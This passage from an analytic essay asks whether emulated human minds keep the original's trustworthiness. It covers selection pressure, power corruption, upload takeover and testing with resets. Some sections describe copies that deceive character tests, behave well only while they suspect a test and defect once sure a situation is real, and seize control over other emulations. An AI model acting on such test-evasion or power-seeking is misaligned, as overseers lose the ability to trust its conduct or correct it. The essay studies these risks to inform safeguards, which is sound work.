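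None of this makes the lawyer dishonest, and a client who knows her can trust her thousandth copy about as much as her first. But someone who trusts contract lawyers because of the varied people who used to do the job now mostly meets copies of one woman he may never have heard of. Some of the favoured traits are also worrying. A pliable person may be honest for an honest employer but go along with a crooked one, and a copy who barely minds being deleted is hard to deter.

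It isn't clear how far operators would have to search for people willing to live like this. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book on machine superintelligence, one participant says that if a large fraction of people would make copies on low wages, selecting for that willingness would still leave many candidates. If half of 1,000 candidates accept the terms, for example, the operator can still choose the most honest of the remaining 500. But another participant replies that some people would agree with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy, most obviously egoists who don't identify with their copies. An operator who relied on those volunteers would be selecting people who don't care what happens to someone exactly like them.

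### The best hour of her career

Selection can also be made among moments in a single emulation's life. Shulman's method starts every short job from a copy's most productive moment, which requires no edits. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting the copy learn what the task requires, then saving that new state and using copies of it for the separate parts. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or about 24,000 times in a working year.

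This is among the safer kinds of selection, because the copy really was in that state once and nothing terrible happened. But the researcher was seldom in it. If she was at her peak for 1% of her working time, and her chances to cheat were spread evenly, only about three of her 300 clean occasions came while she was in that state. By the same 95% standard that gave 1% for the full record, three clean occasions alone are consistent with a breach rate as high as 63%. The other 297 are still strong evidence, because they involved the same brain, but they are weaker evidence if her peak state is very unlike her ordinary ones.

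Perhaps the woman being emulated works fastest when she is absorbed in a problem and impatient with interruptions. Before she was emulated, the mood passed by lunchtime, and if she had brushed off a colleague's worry about a safety check, she could go back to it in the afternoon. If the operator starts 10,000 copies from a moment when she was in that mood, they all begin work impatient, and he deletes them before the mood wears off.

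### The best of 1,000 variants

The danger is greater when the operator chooses among variants that differ more deeply, because he has trained or edited each of them in a different way. Suppose he makes 1,000, measures how productive each one is, and keeps the best. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for how far above average the best of *n* draws from a bell curve will be, in standard deviations:

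(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

For *n* = 1,000 this is about 3.24.

Suppose that productivity has a correlation *r* with scruple, meaning reluctance to gain by a breach of trust. If both follow bell curves and are linearly related, a variant *z* standard deviations above the mean in productivity will on average be *r* × *z* standard deviations from the mean in scruple. With a correlation of −0.2, invented for illustration, the winner's expected scruple is −0.2 × 3.24, or about 0.65 standard deviations below the mean, which is lower than that of about three quarters of the variants.

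| Variants | Winner's productivity | Scruple if *r* = −0.2 | Scruple if *r* = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.54 | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | −0.65 | +0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | +4.86 | −0.97 | +0.97 |

These figures assume that the operator measures productivity perfectly, selects once, and knows nothing about scruple. Choosing the best of ten does nearly half as much harm as choosing the best of 1,000, so an operator can't make selection safe just by choosing from fewer variants. If the correlation is positive, selecting for productivity improves scruple by the same amount.

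The average understates the risk, because trust often depends on avoiding the worst variants. About 2.3% of all variants are more than two standard deviations below average in scruple. The chance that the winner among 1,000 variants is one of them is about 8% when *r* is −0.2 and about 0.4% when *r* is +0.2.

A drop of 0.65 standard deviations is more serious the more the variants differ. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that we can convert these results to any bell curve by multiplying by its standard deviation. One person's saved states from ordinary working days have nearly the same connections and memories. They differ mainly in mood, tiredness and what happened that week, and states saved five minutes apart are almost duplicates. Edited variants can differ in anything an engineer can change. Suppose, again for illustration, that saved states vary a tenth as much in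 scruple as people do, and edited variants half as much. Choosing the best of 1,000 would then lower expected scruple by about 0.06 standard deviations for saved states and 0.32 for edited variants, measured on the scale of differences between people.

The first figure would be higher if the states came from several subjective centuries, because her character might have drifted over that time. An operator who picks the best hour from 300 years may be choosing among versions of her so different that they are effectively different people.

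Operators also have a reason to increase the variation. Hanson says emulations would want low variance in productivity among workers but high variance among trainees. A firm that trains 100 copies and makes a million copies of the best one loses little if the other 99 fail, so it will prefer risky training methods that occasionally work very well. If those methods also double the variation in scruple, they double the loss of scruple from each round of selection.

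### Repeated rounds

Repeated selection does more harm than a single selection from a larger pool. Suppose the operator splits the same total of 1,000 copies into ten rounds of 100, each time making new variants of the last winner. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. At a correlation of −0.2, each round therefore lowers expected scruple by 0.5 standard deviations, and ten rounds lower it by 5. For edited variants, which vary half as much as people do, that is 2.5 standard deviations on the human scale. If the original was more scrupulous than 98% of people, the final winner would be expected to be somewhat less scrupulous than the average person.

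This calculation assumes that each winner passes on everything that made her win, that the new variants are centred on her and differ as much as the old ones did, and that the correlation stays the same. The first assumption suits emulations better than cattle, because a copy inherits everything, while a calf inherits only part of what made its mother a good milker. The other assumptions are more doubtful. Progress in animal breeding often stops eventually, and an operator might also run out of useful variations.

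Shulman expected most alterations to do harm, which would make the average new variant less productive than her parent. This would slow the operator's progress, but selection would lower scruple by just as much as before. If the average edit lowered productivity by one standard deviation, for example, each round would raise it by 1.5 standard deviations instead of 2.5.

### Evolving cleverer emulations

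Some people who worry about AI have considered taking selection much further, by running an evolutionary algorithm on uploaded brains. The program would make many small changes, test the resulting minds, keep the most intelligent and repeat. Eventually one of them might be clever enough to improve herself deliberately, or to design a safe AI. This appeals to them because the process starts with human values. If it only partly corrupted those values, the result might be much worse than ideal but still far better than extinction. But human brains also have a capacity for malice, so outcomes worse than extinction would be slightly more likely.

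The proposal accepts that selecting for intelligence would probably change values, because nobody understands brains well enough to raise intelligence without disturbing values. This would happen even if intelligence and scrupulousness were uncorrelated. Each selected emulation's scrupulousness would differ from her parent's by a random amount, typically about one standard deviation, and nothing in the process would correct it. The typical total change would be about three standard deviations after ten rounds and about ten after 100. The change could be in either direction, but someone chosen for her exceptional honesty has more room to get worse than better.

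The suggested remedy is to make the generations long, so that each improved generation would have time to study the algorithm and redesign it to disturb values less before the next one began. Another option is to stop once the minds are modestly cleverer than humans and have them work directly on safe AI. Both plans require restraint from everyone able to run the algorithm, so they are better suited to heavy regulation or a monopoly.

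Long generations would help if the improved minds still cared about the original goal. But the first few generations would have to rely on the cruder algorithm, and the minds who then repaired it would already have drifted and might carefully preserve the wrong values. Human supervision would also be difficult. At a speed factor of 1,000, a generation of ten subjective years lasts less than four days, so a human team that wanted a month to examine each generation would have to pause the emulations. Other emulations running at the same speed could supervise more easily, because testing whether a mind can solve hard problems takes subjective time and the process would look slow to them.

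A second selection effect acts on who runs the experiment. Most random changes to a brain would do damage, so an emulation who used this method on herself would create many psychologically broken copies. The emulations willing to do that are probably not the ones most careful to preserve their values.

The method may not work at all if Hanson is right that poorly understood brains will allow only limited tweaks. Brains seem fairly resilient, since some people live capable lives after surgeons remove half of their brain, but surviving damage is much easier than becoming cleverer. Still, an evolutionary algorithm doesn't require anyone to understand the improvements it finds, so ignorance alone wouldn't prevent it from working.

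### Whether productive copies are honest

The pessimistic figures above all assume a negative correlation, but Hanson gives reasons to expect a positive one. He looks at which traits go with productivity today and concludes that the most successful emulations would tend to be smart, gritty, mindful, conscientious, agreeable and non-neurotic, as well as married and religious. Most of these traits would reassure an employer. People who keep promises and get on with colleagues tend to be useful at work, and cheats often get caught over long careers among people who talk to each other.

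However, Hanson also expects emulations to act like people who gain and keep power today, by promoting themselves more, flattering their bosses more and criticising their bosses less. A copy could be diligent, pleasant and punctual and still fail to mention that a safety check was wrong. Reporting the error requires a willingness to disappoint an employer, and a market could select against that trait while selecting for conscientiousness in most other respects.

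The sign of the correlation therefore depends largely on what the operator counts as productivity. If he counts how many analyses the researcher's copies finish in an hour, a copy who skips the checks will beat one who spends a tenth of her time on them. If he waits a year and counts how many analyses turned out to be right, the careful copy will probably win. Long jobs with the same clients favour honesty because there is time for breaches to be discovered. One-hour jobs followed by deletion favour it much less, because a copy who skipped a check is gone before anyone notices. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work.

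The sign of the correlation may also differ between people in general and the few candidates an operator seriously considers. Suppose a firm shortlists anyone who gets enough done, whether through talent or care. Careless people will make the shortlist only if they are unusually talented. Talent and care can then be negatively correlated on the shortlist even if they are unrelated in the population, and a firm that picks the most talented candidate will tend to pick someone careless.

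### Choosing for benevolence

An operator can also select directly for good character. Shulman proposed shaping early emulations to be benevolent "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation", before competition shaped them differently. They could then form benevolent superorganisms, and perhaps a global authority that preserved more human influence over the future. He pointed out that the methods for finding productive copies would also work for finding trustworthy ones. An operator could exhaustively test some copies of a saved state, inspect their software, and use other copies of the same state for the real work.

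Choosing whom to emulate is probably the best opportunity to select for scrupulousness, because people differ so much. If reputation had a correlation of 0.5 with scrupulousness, the person with the best reputation among 1,000 candidates would on average be 1.6 standard deviations more scrupulous than the rest. That margin is valuable, but five rounds of choosing the most productive of 1,000 edited variants would erase it if each round reduced scrupulousness by 0.32 standard deviations.

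Selecting for scruple as well could prevent that loss, and would sacrifice little productivity if the operator could measure scruple accurately. Suppose he discards the less scrupulous half of 1,000 variants and then keeps the most productive of the rest. Even if scruple and productivity have a correlation of −0.2, he loses only about an eighth of the gain in productivity, and the variant he keeps is on average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in scruple. But if his test has a correlation of only 0.3 with actual scruple, the variant he keeps is on average about a third of a standard deviation below the mean. That is better than the 0.65 below that he would get by selecting for productivity alone, but he may wrongly believe that he has prevented the loss.

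The copy who scores highest on a test of character will usually owe part of her score to being unusually good at the test itself. If half the variation in scores comes from scruples and half from unrelated skills, such as guessing what the examiner wants, the top scorer among 1,000 will on average be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in both. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows that with about 190 candidates, two measures need a correlation of about 0.92 before the winner on one has an even chance of winning on the other. It adds that this needn't matter much, since the winner will still be well above average on both. That is true of most skills, but a test of character also favors copies who are good at looking honest, and this skill is dangerous in the few who are dishonest.

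Suppose 990 of 1,000 variants are honest and ten are skilled deceivers. An examiner interviews them repeatedly and rejects any who admit to doubts about her instructions. In each interview, an honest variant has a 50% chance of mentioning a doubt, and a deceiver never does. After five interviews, about 31 honest variants and all ten deceivers remain, so the share of deceivers has risen from 1% to 24%. After ten interviews, about one honest variant and all ten deceivers remain.

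## Giving a copy powers the original never held

Giving an emulation new powers may make her untrustworthy even if the operator has avoided every problem described so far. Suppose he makes an exact copy of the researcher, never edits her or selects among variants, and runs her for only a few subjective days. He then puts her in charge of a data centre that houses 10,000 other emulations. If power corrupts people, it will corrupt her just as it would have corrupted the original, because she has the same weakness. A more accurate scan doesn't help, since it copies that weakness along with her honesty.

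The argument fails at premise 4. On each of the 300 occasions when the researcher behaved well, she had a boss, colleagues who could report her and a career to lose.

### Powers that no person has held

A sped-up copy can plan while her supervisors are still reading her last message, and if she is copied many times, she can work in a thousand places at once. She can also have direct access to the computers that run banks, laboratories and other emulations. If she has a saved state that her enemies can't reach, they can't end her life by deleting one copy or punish her by locking that copy up. *3. Uploading*, an essay from a series on AI and ethics, adds that uploads could probably merge similar copies and communicate much faster than by talking. It warns that a corruptible person with even mildly superhuman abilities would be a real-life evil genius, and that even a very moral person might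 become a meddling autocrat.

A copy can also use other copies of herself as staff. A human ruler needs soldiers to obey him, accountants to keep quiet and clerks to process his orders, and any of them can refuse, leak or change sides. Suppose a crooked scheme needs 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 go along with it is about 8%. If the 50 are copies of one person and all respond alike, that chance rises to 95%. The real figure would be somewhere in between, because a copy who has spent a subjective year as an accountant differs somewhat from the one giving the orders, and the copies might quarrel over who should be in charge. But a ruler with such a staff hardly needs anyone else's cooperation, and that need has been one of the main checks on bad rulers.

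Hanson argues that strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, partly because a ruler could run faster than her subjects. Human dictators have time to read only a few of the reports they receive, so they leave most decisions to deputies who may deceive them. A faster ruler could read much more, and could respond to a revolt while the rebels are still arranging to meet.

An operator can pause the copy. A commenter on *3. Uploading* suggested that society could power down troublesome uploads or copy them less often. This is a good safeguard as long as somebody else controls the switch, but a copy who runs the data centre may control it herself.

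*3. Uploading* argues that virtual palaces would not satisfy a ruler in a virtual world, even though they cost almost nothing, because rulers also want security, admiration and obedience, which they can get only from other people. It adds that dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to step down safely.

### Three explanations for bad rulers

At least three things could explain why many rulers behave badly, and each has different implications for a copy of someone who never sought power.

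Power may change people's character. If it does, the researcher's copy is at roughly the same risk as anyone else, and her record is almost no help in predicting the change, because nothing in it could have triggered one.

Power may instead reveal motives a person already had. Some people behave well mainly because they expect to be caught if they don't, and once nobody can catch them they do what they always wanted to do. Most of the researcher's record would then be weak evidence of how her copy would use power, since other people were watching. But the few times when nobody was watching would be very informative. If she once managed a budget that nobody audited, and an accountant found years later that she had spent it properly, that would be better evidence than dozens of occasions when she behaved well with her boss in the room.

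The third possibility is that people who seek power differ from the rest of us to begin with. History's tyrants would then be a misleading guide to how most people would use power, and a copy of someone reluctant to take power would be much safer than those tyrants were. An operator who advertises for ambitious volunteers would lose this advantage.

All three explanations could be partly true, and comparing powerful people with others can't separate them. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* mentions a German study in which 76 people imprisoned for serious white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers who had stayed out of prison. Perhaps narcissists seek powerful jobs, perhaps power lets them do what they already wanted, or perhaps their jobs made them narcissistic. To tell these apart, researchers have to give power to people who didn't ask for it.

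### Experiments that assign power at random

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes the classic experiment, which the psychologist David Kipnis ran in 1972. Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers in a simulated company, and told half of them that they could offer raises, cut pay or transfer people. These managers relied on persuasion alone in 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker (16%). The other managers always did, but they had no other option, so the comparison shows very little.

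Managers with power gave their workers lower ratings and were much less likely to think the workers were self-motivated. About five of the 14 managers with power (35%) wanted to meet their worker for a coffee, compared with about 11 of the 14 other managers (79%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

MacLellan repeated the simulation with seven students. All four who had power used it to offer their workers a raise, but he counted only threats and concluded that managers had become reluctant to use their power. Seven students were also too few to settle the matter.

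Later experiments were larger and used real money. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues appointed 162 Swiss business students as leaders for the first of two experiments in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide points worth cash with followers in the same room. Leaders could leave everyone's pay alone, give up 10 points so that the followers gained more, or take 50 extra points for themselves, which cost the followers 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option of taking 150 points, which cost the followers 180. The table gives the estimated share of leaders who took points from their followers.

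| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Ambition can't explain these differences, because the researchers assigned power at random. But the groups differed in more than power. Leaders with three followers took the same total from them, so each follower lost 20 points instead of 60, which may have felt less cruel. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, so it increased temptation as well as power. An operator would also have trouble separating the effects of power from those of these other differences. A copy in charge of 10,000 emulations could take a great deal in total while taking very little from each.

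In the second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions in three stages. Before they knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers in the second stage and the bigger temptation in the third. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 19% of those who gained power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 47% of those who didn't gain power. The estimated chance that those who gained power would choose selfishly five times out of five rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third, while for the others it stayed at about 14%.

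Bendahan and colleagues had also given the students a personality questionnaire weeks earlier. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of gaining power. If power only revealed character, we would expect the dishonest students to get worse and the honest ones to stay about the same. The finding is therefore some evidence that power changes people, though a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups. It also suggests that an honest original is still worth choosing, because her copy would behave better at first, even if power then made her worse.

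Neither experiment closely resembles the situation of a trusted copy. The leaders were business students about 21 years old, and in the second experiment they earned an average of $59. None of them had a 20-year record of good conduct. Kipnis's experiment also used business students, and MacLellan cites a 1973 study in which business students scored as more manipulative than working managers.

*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) describes a similar experiment that separates two kinds of power. Leaders with more followers showed less principled moral reasoning, while leaders with more options were more able to act selfishly. So power over more people may change how someone thinks, whereas having more options mostly lets her act on what she already wants. A copy in charge of a data centre would have both kinds of power.

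Testosterone seems to matter too. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, gaining power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) also studied the hormone, as a possible reason why only some people misuse power, and favoured the idea that power corrupts by making people feel entitled. The operator of an emulation can lower its testosterone by changing a number. But Bendahan and colleagues only measured the hormone, so the operator can't tell from their result whether lowering it would help. Lowering it would also be an edit, with all the usual risks.

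### People whom power improves

Power sometimes makes people behave better. MacLellan describes an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), who asked students to divide work between themselves and an absent person. Students who tended to see relationships as exchanges gave the other person more of the work, while those who felt responsible for other people's needs took more themselves. In another 2001 experiment, Overbeck and Park asked people to play professors or students arranging a meeting by email. The professors, who had more power, remembered more about the exchange, possibly because they felt more responsible for it.

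DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, which is roughly how important being moral is to a person's self-image. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one.

This would be very good news for an operator with a scrupulous original, because more power might even improve her copy's conduct. But it is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty did not protect the Swiss students. The two groups of researchers measured different traits, and they may also have studied different kinds of power. *When, why, and how do powerholders “feel the power”?* (Tost, 2015) distinguishes the power a person's position gives her from the power she feels she has. DeCelles and colleagues studied the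 feeling, while the Swiss leaders had actual control over other people's money. The Swiss result is probably the better guide to a copy that controls a data centre, though it would be rash to rely on either.

Much of the other research on feeling powerful is weaker than it looks. Experimenters often create the feeling by priming, which means asking people to remember or imagine having power. Bendahan and colleagues warn that participants may guess what the experimenter expects. Remembered power can also have different effects from real power. Mead and colleagues note that people felt better about themselves after recalling a time when they had power, but not after actually controlling a group task. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) tested at 20 universities whether priming people with power makes them worse at taking another person's perspective, and found almost no effect. An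 operator should therefore give more weight to experiments with real power, even though there are fewer of them.

*Notes on the Psychology of Power* reports that power makes people less sensitive to disapproval, and Galinsky et al. (2008) argue that it makes them pursue their goals more directly. If so, a powerful copy who cared about safety might insist on a test that everybody else wanted to skip. But she might also be wrongly certain about something else and ignore the people who tried to correct her.

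### Winners and losers of elections

Close elections provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Candidates who narrowly win and those who narrowly lose all wanted power, and luck largely decided which of them got it, so any later differences between the two groups are probably effects of holding office.

*MPs for Sale?* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2009) applied this method to the estates that British politicians left when they died. Winning a seat almost doubled the wealth of Conservative MPs, largely because it brought them well-paid outside jobs such as company directorships. The study detected no gain for Labour MPs. Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that this was because trade unions had enough control over the party to stop its MPs from working for other clients. Outside jobs were legal, so the study doesn't show that office made anyone dishonest, but it does suggest that the effect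 of power depends a lot on who can still restrain the person who holds it.

Enemark and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, asked Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election to play games that measured reciprocity, the willingness to return a favour. Those who had held office were more reciprocal. This is evidence that office can change how people behave, but the change isn't clearly bad, because politicians need reciprocity both to keep honest bargains and to repay bribes.

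Everyone in the two studies had stood for office, so neither provides much evidence about reluctant rulers. The laboratory experiments are more relevant because they gave power to people who hadn't asked for it, many of whom still misused it.

### An evolutionary explanation

Yudkowsky suggested in his essay *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008) that evolution may have made people prone to being corrupted by power. A young rebel who sincerely believes he would rule better than the current chief will attract more allies than one who is obviously lying. Once he becomes chief, though, he will leave more descendants if he uses his position to benefit himself and his family. Evolution could therefore favour people who mean what they say before they have power, then find reasons that seem good to them for behaving differently once they have it.

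If this is right, the researcher's promises are weak evidence about what her copy would do, even if she is sincere. It also weakens the case for emulations as a "relatively known quantity", because a faithful emulation would share this human weakness. A designed AI might have terrible goals, but it wouldn't necessarily have this weakness.

There are good reasons to doubt the explanation. People may misuse power simply because they benefit and nobody can punish them, which would require no special instinct. Evolution may also have favoured restraint. Many hunter-gatherer groups mock, abandon or kill men who try to dominate them, so a man who became a bully as soon as he had the chance might have left few children. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with people who become more responsible when they have power, unless it allows for several different instincts, which would make it hard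 to test.

How an operator should guard against misuse depends on which account is right. If people misuse power because they no longer face consequences, he can impose consequences on his copy. If feeling powerful sets off an old instinct, he would also have to keep her from feeling powerful, which is difficult if she can see that 10,000 emulations do what she tells them.

### Whether uploads could restrain one another

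In the 2025 debate on uploading, the essayist proposed carefully choosing the first few batches of people to upload. One commenter replied that this seemed "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier" than his own plan to pause AI development until philosophers understood much better how to reason about values. He feared that power would corrupt even well-chosen uploads. He also worried that selfish values might survive careful reflection, so that an upload who thought for long enough might decide that she ought to put herself first.

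The commenter was apparently Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years. The commenter referred readers to two of Wei Dai's essays for background on his own thinking, and an Effective Altruism Forum user credits Wei Dai with a similar plan to begin with a pause.

The essay's author replied that he wanted to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. He said that if a few of them turned out to be evil, the rest would band together to enforce norms, as people do now.

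This is a reasonable answer if the uploads are different people with similar amounts of power. Suppose there are ten of them, and power has a 10% chance of corrupting each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that it corrupts six or more is about one in 7,000. But if power affects most people in the same way, it could corrupt all ten together, and the probability might be closer to 10%. The risk of them all being corrupted together would be even greater if they were copies of one person.

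The uploads would also have to remain about equally powerful, which is hard when one of them can make a thousand copies of herself. *3. Uploading* would give each original one vote for all her copies to share, which would stop her from winning elections by copying herself but not from using the copies as an army. The essay predicts that uploads would compete to improve themselves, and gives the example of somebody with an IQ of 1,000 who is helpless against a Stalin with an IQ of 10,000. It concludes that only a legal system run by a trustworthy AI, at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload, could keep order. That might work, but people would first have to build a trustworthy AI, and many supporters of uploading hope to use uploading because they doubt that anyone can build one.

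Uploads also can't restrain behaviour they can't see. Another participant in the debate feared that people would run private servers full of emulations and treat them however they liked. He added that governments respect people's rights partly because people could rise up, which emulations on somebody else's server couldn't do.

Wei Dai also asked why the first uploads would let anyone else in after they had gained power. The essay's author said that if he were one of them, he would probably upload many like-minded people and wouldn't take over. He may well mean it, but most of the Swiss students had also said beforehand what a responsible leader should do, and only about a fifth of those who gained power stuck to it. The author also thought that a small team of early emulations might have to take some decisive action to make the world safe. Nobody could restrain the team while it was doing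 so.

He was more confident about planning. When someone objected that uploading would allow bigger differences in power than ever before, he replied that people would put an enormous amount of work into a plan once the technology looked practical. That is plausible, but some of the planners might expect to be uploaded first.

### Why the change can be immediate

Value drift takes subjective time, so an operator can slow it by running a copy more slowly. This doesn't work for the effects of power, because they can appear within minutes. Leaders in the first Swiss experiment made only one decision, in a session of about 15 minutes, and those with more power behaved worse.

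Bendahan and colleagues offer a simple model that helps to explain this. Suppose a leader chooses an amount *x* to take, and social norms allow her to take up to *n*. Her satisfaction is

*U*(*x*) = *L* + *lx* − *c* × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

where *L* is what she starts with, *l* is what she gains from each unit she takes, and *c* is the guilt or discomfort she feels for each unit beyond the norm. Up to *n* she feels no guilt. Beyond *n*, each further unit gives her *l* and costs her *c*, so she breaks the norm only if *l* is greater than *c*. The researchers assume that *c* falls as her power grows.

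Suppose that *l* is 5 and the original's *c* was 8. She never broke a norm, because it was never worth it to her. If power halves her copy's *c* to 4, breaking the norm becomes worthwhile. In this model the copy then takes as much as she can, because every further unit also gives her more than it costs. Someone whose *c* was 80 would have had the same spotless record, but would still keep to the norm after her *c* was halved. The record shows only that the original's *c* was above 5.

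Real people are less consistent than this model, and many of the Swiss leaders were selfish in some rounds and fair in others. But the model shows how a long good record can end on the first day in a new job. If an operator gives 10,000 copies of the researcher the same new powers, the copies may all cross the threshold on the same day.

Some of the effects could be gradual. In Kipnis's experiment, the more often managers with power had tried to influence their workers, the less they thought of them. A copy who gives orders for years might come to despise the people who obey her, even if she behaved well at first.

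### Authority that the record covers

The safest way to use inherited trust is to give a copy only the kinds of power that the original held. If a researcher ran a team of six for ten years, with an annual budget and a director who could overrule her, her record is decent evidence about how her copy would run a similar team, but much weaker evidence about how it would run a data centre.

An operator who needs to give her more authority should limit how many people are under her and what she can do to them, because increasing either one alone made leaders more selfish. He can give her more control over her own work. *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and links the harmful effects to power over others. So a copy could probably choose her own methods, hours and surroundings without much danger. But she shouldn't be able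 to pause, edit or delete other emulations without somebody else's agreement.

Her staff should be copies of other people, or ordinary humans, so that she needs the cooperation of minds that might refuse. A mixed staff would lose some of the efficiency that makes copying attractive, because it would be slower to train and would argue more. But some of those arguments would be the refusals the operator wants.

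Punishment should also remain possible, because the copy still has something to lose if the operator controls the only saved states and the power supply. He could also give her a safe way to step down. *3. Uploading* suggests, half seriously, that the world might be better off with a comfortable witness-protection programme for retiring dictators. A copy who knew that she could resign and keep running in pleasant surroundings would have less reason to cling to her post.

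He could also increase her authority in small steps and watch how she behaves, but this helps only if he can still reverse each step after taking it. In the threshold model, she behaves perfectly until her authority reaches the threshold, and by then she may control enough to prevent him from taking that authority back.

The operator's record has the same gap. He has probably never had 10,000 workers who couldn't quit and whom he could pause or delete whenever he liked, so the people who trust him to supervise her should place similar limits on him.

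## Renewing trust by testing and resetting

An operator who has sped up, edited or promoted a copy can no longer rely on the original's record alone. But he can collect new evidence about the copy herself, in ways no employer of humans ever could. He can put her in a staged situation, watch what she does, and restart her from the same saved state as often as he likes. He can also stop her before she has had time to change much.

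### Shulman's proposal

Shulman combined these methods in his paper on superorganisms. The operator first saves an emulation's state, so that every copy he starts from it begins with the same motives and loyalties. He then starts many copies purely for testing. He gives them psychological tests, stages situations such as the offer of a bribe, and observes their software directly while they decide. If he is satisfied, he starts other copies from the same state and gives them real work. He ends each working copy after a limited time, before its experiences can change its values, and replaces it with a fresh one. In a superorganism, the copies would consent to this.

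It helps that the working copies never take the tests. A human employee who passes an integrity test remembers it and may have learned what the examiner looks for. A working copy starts from the state saved before any testing, and the results still apply to her because she and the test subjects began as the same file. Premise 2, which requires two minds to share a mechanism, is much safer to assume here than for a scan of a brain.

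Ending copies early also makes the testing easier. Forethought points out that if an operator resets a system often, the system has less time to stray and testers can concentrate on shorter inputs. A copy who lives for an hour can read only a few dozen pages and have a conversation or two, so testers have far fewer possible experiences to consider than they would for a copy who lives for ten years.

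Hanson expects emulations to use short-lived copies anyway, because these "spurs" are cheap. An emulation makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires by the time the day is over. Many spur tasks would take a subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds of real time at 1,000 times human speed. Spurs are also good at keeping secrets. A police spur could read a firm's private files, report only the crimes she found, and then end without revealing anything else. Hanson also describes a "safe", in which two emulations each place a spur. The spurs can talk freely inside, but only a single yes or no comes out. An outside inspector who trusted the hardware might use a safe to check whether a firm had edited its workers, without learning the firm's trade secrets.

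### What 3,000 clean tests show

If an emulation goes through 3,000 independent staged situations without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate, a tenth of the bound from the researcher's whole career. If each situation took an hour, the tests would cost $60 million to $240 million at the 2026 memo's prices. One machine could finish them in three hours on cheap hardware at a speed factor of 1,000.

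Independent tests are hard to design. If the correlation between results were even 0.01, 3,000 tests would provide about as much information as 97 independent ones, and the bound would be about 3%. The operator could therefore learn less from 3,000 variations on the same bribe than from 300 occasions in an ordinary career, if those occasions were reasonably varied.

The bound also covers only situations like those he staged. If they all involved money or falsified results, he has learned very little about how she would treat 10,000 emulations under her control. Forethought suggests staging far more high-stakes situations than would arise naturally. The testers might let the subject see suspicious behaviour that she ought to report, or put her at the centre of a crisis. Few careers contain many such moments, so these tests could provide evidence that her record lacks.

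Testing can also measure drift directly. Forethought considers what testers could learn about a human if they had as many digital copies of him as they wanted. They could put the copies through thousands of conversations, each with a different partner and some highly stressful. They could give some copies drugs and let others spend years in various environments. At 1,000 times human speed, a 20-year trial takes about a week, so an operator could see how 100 copies turned out before letting any working copy run for that long.

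Forethought thinks the conversations and simulations alone should give an excellent understanding of a person's goals. That is plausible for someone who has nothing to hide, if her simulated years resemble the real ones. But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that anyone can easily separate the values in a large mind from the rest of it, and warns that finding and removing differences in values might be quite expensive.

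### When the copy suspects a test

Hanson expects emulations to agree to enter, now and then, simulations they can't tell from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect she was in one, and Hanson thinks this would make her especially loyal and reliable.

If he is right, the same suspicion makes tests less informative. Suppose a selfish copy would gain one unit from a real breach of trust but lose nine if it was a test. She will cheat only if she thinks the chance of a test is below 10%. An operator who is known to stage thousands of tests will see her refuse every bribe, exactly as an honest copy would. If the operator initially put the chance that this saved state was selfish in this way at 1%, he should still put it at 1% after 3,000 clean results.

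Her caution also makes her behave well at work, as long as she thinks the work might be a test. For many jobs this is enough, because the operator needs good conduct more than good motives. It stops being enough once she is sure that a situation is real, and she could behave perfectly until then. Forethought gives an extreme example from cryptography. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from a big enough product is practically impossible. If a copy received a message containing the factors of a famous product that nobody had managed to factor, she would know that her testers hadn't written it. Years of detailed news from outside, which would be very expensive to fake, might also convince her, as might finding that she controlled the computers that run the tests.

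Forethought suggests using testers who are at least as competent as their subject, because they will notice any flaw that would give a test away and can design tests that leave her unsure whether she is being tested. Fresh copies of the researcher could do this job, provided nobody had enhanced the subject. Forethought also suggests that the operator could closely supervise a copy whenever she met something that no test could have included.

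The operator could also look inside her mind. Forethought would treat a subject's attempts to work out whether she was in a test as a warning sign, presumably because she might behave differently if she wasn't. This sign would be less useful among Hanson's emulations, since honest copies would wonder too. Forethought also suggests making a subject certain that nobody is testing her by changing her beliefs, so that her behaviour would be very good evidence. But nobody knows how to find a single belief in a brain, and the change would itself be an edit, with possible side effects on the behaviour under test. A lie detector seems more achievable. The operator could ask thousands of copies to lie and train the detector on the recordings, though lying on request may look different in the brain from lying to protect oneself.

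### What a reset undoes

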